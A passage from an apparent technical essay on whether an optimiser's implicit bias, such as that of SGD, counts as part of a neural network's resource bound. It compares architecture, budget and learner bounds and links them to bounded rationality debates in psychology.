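Practical Muon uses approximations that can make it lose the bias of its idealised version. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) analyses the quick calculation that Muon uses to equalise the singular values, including a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The paper finds that the weights can stay within a bounded distance of those that gradient descent would produce.

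### What the optimiser changes

The architecture and the starting weights seem to explain much of why large networks generalise at all. Random weights that fit the training data do much better than chance on new data, and larger starting weights can weaken this tendency to generalise without changing which functions the network can represent. The evidence that SGD adds little to this tendency is strongest for easy tasks with thousands of examples. With a few dozen examples, gradient training did better than random sampling by up to 30 points.

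The optimiser has a clearer effect on which of several workable solutions a network learns. The vertical boundary in the three-cluster task comes from gradient descent, because the sign rule finds a better boundary with the same network and unlimited data. The common code in the routing task also depends on the optimiser. When SGD and Adam share a preference, as they do for the digit in the joined images, the preference could come from the architecture, the loss or the data, and comparing the two optimisers cannot show which.

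Removing the preference for strong patterns can reduce performance because several solutions often fit the training data. In the routing task, the training data don't rule out 14 separate solutions, but gradient descent finds the shared one because many combinations reinforce it. An optimiser that ignores the strength of patterns doesn't use that reinforcement. Performance can also fall when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In the earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a method that equalised learning speeds ended with lower accuracy on ordinary new digits.

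## Should the bias count as part of the resource bound?

When a different optimiser finds a better function for the same architecture, as the sign rule does in the three-cluster task, we can say either that gradient descent failed to find the best function or that it found the best function it can find. Both descriptions fit every measurement and differ only in whether they hold the optimiser fixed along with the architecture.

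To make the difference precise, let $R$ be the set of functions that count as available to the network. If $\tilde f$ is the trained network and $L(f)$ is the expected loss of a function $f$, then

$$\text{shortfall relative to } R = L(\tilde f) - \min_{f \in R} L(f)$$

$R$ always contains $\tilde f$, so the shortfall is never negative, and removing other functions from $R$ can never increase it. In the invented mushroom example, the smooth-function procedure returned a network with an 11% error rate, which is 4 percentage points worse than the best function the architecture can represent and 2 points worse than the best smooth function. If $R$ contains only the trained network, the shortfall is zero. A tight enough bound can therefore make any failure count as a success, so the choice of bound needs a justification.

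### Only the architecture counts

The strictest choice, which we can call the architecture bound, puts every function the architecture can represent into $R$. Any network that predicts worse than the best function in $R$ then falls short, whatever the reason.

Russell and Subramanian's distinction between a machine and its programs supports this choice. They call a behaviour feasible on a machine if some program running on it produces that behaviour on time. Designers control the program, so it is fair to compare it with every other program the machine could run. Gradient descent is part of how designers choose a neural network's program, so its biases belong to the design method and do not change what the machine can do.

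In their analysis of learning, they likewise count errors in the learned rules as suboptimality, even when the only cause is a shortage of examples.

Russell and Subramanian leave open how the definition applies to agents that learn while they run. A transformer does this when it adapts to the examples in its input. Its method for adapting, such as counting the balls drawn so far from an urn, is part of the program, so the architecture bound applies to it. The bound doesn't cover the gradient descent that produced the method. They add that a learning agent with too small a program may have no stable best configuration and may have to keep rewriting itself.

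The architecture bound has the advantage that we can prove a shortfall by giving explicit weights that perform better than the trained ones. But it also counts errors that a learner could have avoided only by luck. For example, a network falls short under this bound if it learns a slow wave when the target was a faster wave with the same values at every training point.

### Data and computation count too

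A wider view of the limits, the budget bound, also includes the amount of data and computation. It compares training procedures. Let $\mathcal{A}_C$ be the set of all procedures that finish within $C$ operations, $P$ a data distribution that the learner might face, and $S$ a training set of $n$ examples from $P$. If procedure $A$ returns the function $A(S)$, the best procedure is

$$A^* = \operatorname{argmin}_{A \in \mathcal{A}_C} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\, \mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^n}\left[L_P(A(S))\right]$$

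where $L_P$ is the expected loss on $P$. A training procedure makes the best use of its budget if it does as well as $A^*$ on average.

The average over $P$ is essential. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, point out that no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems. "The best use of the data" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies which problems are likely. In their example, a biologist discovers a new insect species and measures three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The averages of different species are centred on 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The best estimate of the new species' average weights the two kinds of information by their precision:

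$$\frac{10/3^2 + (16+12+15)/2^2}{1/3^2 + 3/2^2} \approx 13.8 \text{ cm}$$

The plain average of the three measurements is 14.3 cm. If the averages of different species were centred on 18 cm instead, the best estimate from the same specimens would be 14.8 cm. A bias can therefore be part of the best use of limited data, provided it matches the problems the learner meets. A preference for smooth functions could be optimal in this sense if most tasks have smooth solutions.

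SGD is still not optimal on its budget. On parity without noise, for example, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits with far less data and computation than SGD can need, and a programmer could then write the answer into the weights of a ReLU network. A combined procedure could try elimination first and run SGD only if the resulting rule doesn't fit all the examples. Checking the fit takes little computation, so this procedure would lose almost nothing on other tasks and gain up to 50 percentage points of accuracy on parity. It would therefore beat SGD on average unless parity tasks are extremely rare.

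The sign rule finds a better boundary than gradient descent in the three-cluster task, but in the routing task SGD finds the shared code and Spectral GD does not. Which optimiser is better on average therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A fair comparison must also count operations instead of steps. Since nobody can try every procedure in $\mathcal{A}_C$, experiments can show that SGD is not optimal on a budget but can't show that it is.

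Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster or larger, it does at least as well as any other program on the original machine. For example, they construct a program that doesn't know how long it has to decide. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadline does on the original machine.

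A looser test is whether SGD can match the best procedure when given a fixed multiple of the data and steps. Longer training is often enough for a given sum of sine waves. SGD fails the test on parity, because the multiple it needs keeps growing with the number of relevant bits.

With limited resources, the best strategy may not resemble the ideal one. Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that simple heuristics can beat approximate Bayesian inference that uses the same resources, and that exact calculation sometimes takes fewer resources than approximation. So a network that sorts 500 coloured digits by colour may be making the best use of its data, although the colour rule is nothing like the best-in-class rule.

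### The learning rule counts as well

The learner bound admits only the functions that a particular training procedure can reach. It is attractive mainly because it helps predict results that a theory based only on what the architecture can represent would miss. The tangent kernel predicts the order in which a wide network learns sine waves, and allowing for slow learning improves the predicted time of the switch to memorising.

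The main objection is that the learner bound can make optimality trivial. If the bound includes the architecture, the data, the optimiser, its settings, the number of steps, the starting weights and the order of the batches, only one function is left in $R$, and the shortfall is zero by definition. The transformer that gets 1% of its multiplications right is then as optimal as the one that gets all of them right. Calling a network optimal in this sense explains nothing, because no result could contradict it.

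The objection no longer holds if the bound allows more than one outcome. For example, if $R$ contains everything SGD can reach with any settings, it includes both the CIFAR-10 network with the largest starting weights and the well-tuned one, which performs far better.

One can also use the learning rule in an explanation without calling the result optimal. In the three-cluster task, a proof about how gradient descent moves the weights explains the vertical boundary, and it would explain it just as well if that boundary were the worst one available.

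Training sometimes optimises a precise quantity other than accuracy. In the proof about linear and complex features, the network that uses only the linear feature has the largest output margin for a fixed total weight size. This claim is not trivial, because other networks with the same architecture have smaller margins. But most users care about correct answers, and a large output margin doesn't guarantee those once the linear feature becomes unreliable.

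### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists face the same problem when they explain a human error as the best use of limited time or memory. Lieder and Griffiths take a position close to the budget bound. Their definition of the best heuristic allows for the effort of thinking and for limited information about the environment, but not for the limits of evolution, development and learning, the processes that have to find the heuristic. Because of those limits, Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. By analogy, a network's limited data would belong in the bound, while the weaknesses of SGD would be a reason to expect the network to fall short of it.

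Rahnev, one of several commentators in the same journal issue, objected that Lieder and Griffiths fail to distinguish a method from an empirical claim. The method is to assume that people use their resources optimally and to generate hypotheses about how the mind works from that assumption. The empirical claim is that people really do use them optimally. Lieder and Griffiths come close to making this claim when they describe people's decision mechanisms as surprisingly resource-rational.

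In their reply, they agreed that the assumption is a way to search through possible mechanisms. They also accepted that their method couldn't prove people resource-rational even if they were, and that its successes show only that the assumption is useful. The same caution applies to the transformers that switch from generalising to memorising. The formula that models them as rational learners fits very well, so it is a good model of their behaviour, but the fit does not prove that they make the best use of their training.

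Bates, Sims and Jacobs complained that researchers can choose a different constraint for each mental ability, such as time for decisions, storage for memory and the number of variables for reasoning, which invites overfitting and just-so stories. They proposed a single kind of constraint for every ability, a limit on how much information the system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that some limits are on time or computation instead. They said their method already requires evidence for each constraint, although they had acknowledged in the original article that researchers often have to estimate constraints by fitting them to behaviour.

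The limits may also result from optimisation. In *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, Musslick and Masís point out that the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people cannot follow two conversations at once. Musslick and Masís suggest this is because both conversations need the same language circuits. A separate circuit for each ear would prevent the interference, but sharing one makes language faster to learn. People need to learn language quickly and rarely need to follow two conversations at once, so the shared circuit may be the better choice.

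Learning can then change the limits. If $B_t$ stands for an agent's limits at time $t$, $c_t$ for the mental operations it carries out and $E$ for its environment, Musslick and Masís write

$$B_{t+1} = \mathcal{L}(c_t, B_t, E)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ describes the effect of learning. For example, practice at doing two tasks together can separate their representations in the brain and reduce the interference.

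The bias of SGD might be a good choice in a similar way. An engineer who expects many tasks with a common structure could choose SGD because it finds shared codes, as it did in the routing task. For someone studying a finished network, the optimiser is already fixed, so its bias can be a constraint instead.

But calling the bias a good choice requires evidence that a person or selection process favoured it for its benefits. Lieder and Griffiths note that adaptation shapes a mechanism only to the extent that the mechanism affects performance. If two optimisers score equally well on the tasks engineers use to compare them, that comparison can't have selected for a bias that affects performance only on other tasks.

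### Scarce resources or incomplete learning

People notice small changes in the angle of a line more easily when the line is nearly horizontal or vertical. These are also the most common angles in natural scenes. The standard explanation, called efficient coding, is that the brain has limited resources and devotes more of them to common inputs. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether gradient descent could produce the same pattern without a limit on resources.

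They measured how strongly a layer of a network responds to a small change in some property $\theta$ of the image, such as the angle of a line:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i} \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the output of unit $i$. They tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All three were most sensitive to changes near horizontal and vertical. These networks have no internal noise when they classify an image, and their inner layers have more units than the image has pixels. A shortage of coding capacity is therefore an unlikely cause.

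Untrained networks did not show the pattern, and shuffling the trained weights destroyed it. When Benjamin and colleagues rotated the training images by 45 degrees, sensitivity to diagonal lines increased, but some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical lines remained. They traced this kind of effect to architectures that combine neighbouring pixels in overlapping squares on a rectangular grid.

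To avoid this influence, they studied colour. One network was more sensitive to hues that appeared more often in the training photographs. After they shifted all the hues by 90 degrees and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted to match.

A simpler experiment rules out scarcity altogether. A linear network was trained to reproduce 32-by-32-pixel patches of greyscale photographs. In its simplest form, the network multiplies each patch $x$ by one matrix $W$. The perfect solution is the identity matrix, which copies the patch exactly and is equally sensitive to every pattern in it. If $W$ starts near zero, gradient descent first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation among the patches, much as networks learned slow waves first in the sine-wave experiments. With unlimited training, the network would learn every pattern completely, so its uneven sensitivity comes entirely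 from stopping early.

Benjamin and colleagues also tried to separate how common a feature is from how useful it is. They trained a three-layer network to sort striped images into 60 classes by angle, with the most common angle three times as frequent as the rarest. They deleted more of the labels for common angles, so that the training set held the same total information about every class. If the rarest angle kept all its labels, for instance, the most common one would lose about 17% of its own. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles.

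They conclude that gradient descent prefers common features more than their usefulness warrants. But in the usual form of cross-entropy, an example with a deleted label adds nothing to the loss, so the most common angle would still supply about 2.5 times as many effective examples as the rarest. Scarce capacity could then also explain the network's preference for that angle, so the linear network gives clearer evidence.

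Benjamin and colleagues distinguish explicit limits, such as noise or a fixed number of neurons, from implicit limits that come from incomplete learning. Both can produce the same pattern of sensitivity, but further learning should affect them differently. Children's ability to see fine detail improves for years. Earlier researchers attributed this to a fall in internal noise, with the code staying optimal. The linear network shows a similar improvement without any noise.

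Longer training is an imperfect test. A network may learn one feature more slowly because it already fits the training data using others, as in gradient starvation. Uneven sensitivity could then persist even if the network has enough capacity.

### Evidence for a constraint

In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that optimal models are most informative when behaviour departs from them. He compares these models to Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers assumed the law was exact and looked for a physical cause whenever a planet strayed from its predicted orbit. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led them to Neptune.

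Icard's main example from psychology is how people sort objects into categories. An ideal reasoner would consider every possible grouping, which takes far too much computation. Sanborn and colleagues found that people behave more like a method that keeps a single grouping, chosen at random according to its probability. Icard then showed in simulations that keeping ten groupings would work better, and he attributed this new discrepancy to mental effort. Keeping a second grouping is worthwhile only if the added effort counts for less than 1–2% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer.

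So far, that constraint is only a guess that removes the discrepancy. Fleig-Goldstein requires that such a constraint also improve predictions elsewhere, and leaves this test to future research. Lieder and Griffiths similarly want researchers to measure constraints independently where possible, and otherwise to judge a model by phenomena it was not designed to fit.

Experiments on networks allow a further test because researchers can change a constraint directly. Binz and colleagues distinguish the number of bits needed to write down a learning algorithm from the time and memory needed to run it, and researchers have limited each in neural networks. In one study they describe, a network with only one hidden unit reproduced several human errors in judging probabilities, including neglecting how common something is in general. The researchers chose that limit before they saw the behaviour,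 and they could remove it.

A constraint therefore belongs in the bound if researchers can measure it without using the behaviour it should explain, if it predicts new cases, and if changing it changes the behaviour as expected. The table applies these tests to constraints proposed for the earlier experiments:

| Proposed constraint | Independent measurement | Prediction of new cases | Effect of changing it |
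|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed of each wave (sine waves) | yes, from the kernel | yes, the order of learning | equalising the speeds removes most of the order |
| Availability of the shortcut (two-feature data) | yes, researchers set it before training | yes, the direction of the bias | greater availability increases the bias |
| Description length (coloured digits) | partly, from the same kind of network trained on one feature at a time | yes, when the network switches features | noisier shortcuts lose out sooner |
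| Slow learning (urns and regression) | no, researchers fit it to the behaviour | yes, for held-out training times and numbers of tasks | no direct test |
| Too few layers (multiplication) | yes, by counting | no | 12 layers fail like two |

These tests apply to the learning rule too. An experiment could contradict a specific constraint such as "gradient descent learns this wave 100 times more slowly", but not "the network learns whatever its training produces", which is true of any result.

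Counting the learning rule as part of the resource bound does not remove the network's shortfall against the bound set by the architecture alone, because a better setting of the weights still exists. The bound should include the learning rule when the aim is to predict what training will produce, but not when the aim is to find out whether the same architecture could do better.

### Inferring a network's algorithm from its task

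If trained networks were optimal, researchers could work out from a network's task alone what the network computes. They would find the best solution to the task and then look for it inside the network. How well this method works depends on which bound the network reaches.

An analyst who relies on the architecture bound expects training to produce the best predictor the architecture allows. Binz and colleagues name two conditions for using a trained network as a stand-in for an ideal Bayesian learner. The network must be able to represent the ideal solution, and training must find it. Wide networks usually meet the first condition. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees the second, although in practice networks trained on many small learning problems often come close to the ideal solution. An analyst who knew only the architecture and the task would wrongly expect the network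 that failed at four-digit multiplication to multiply correctly.

All optimal methods give the same outputs, so a network's perfect answers don't reveal which one it uses. Fleig-Goldstein compares this with an exam, where two students giving the same wrong answer suggests that one copied from the other, but a shared right answer is little evidence of how they reached it. The successful multiplication network gives the same answers as long multiplication, so researchers had to examine its internal values to discover that it stores pairwise products and uses a wave-like code for digits.

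Davis adds that the best method depends on how the system represents its information, so an analyst who fixes the representation and optimises only the method solves only part of the problem. For example, the multiplication network represents digits as waves, so an analyst who assumed it used ordinary numbers might look for the wrong calculation.

Under the budget bound, the analyst also needs to know how much data the network had and which tasks are likely. For the coloured digits, the analyst would then predict a colour rule after a few hundred examples and a digit rule after many more. Under the learner bound, the analyst needs to know the optimiser as well, as the routing task shows. A conclusion about the algorithm in one network may therefore be wrong for another that differs only in its optimiser.

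Whichever bound the analyst starts from, the most useful test inputs are those on which the candidate algorithms disagree. In the invented urn example, the memorising and generalising predictors differ more on draws from the new urn than on draws from the training urn.
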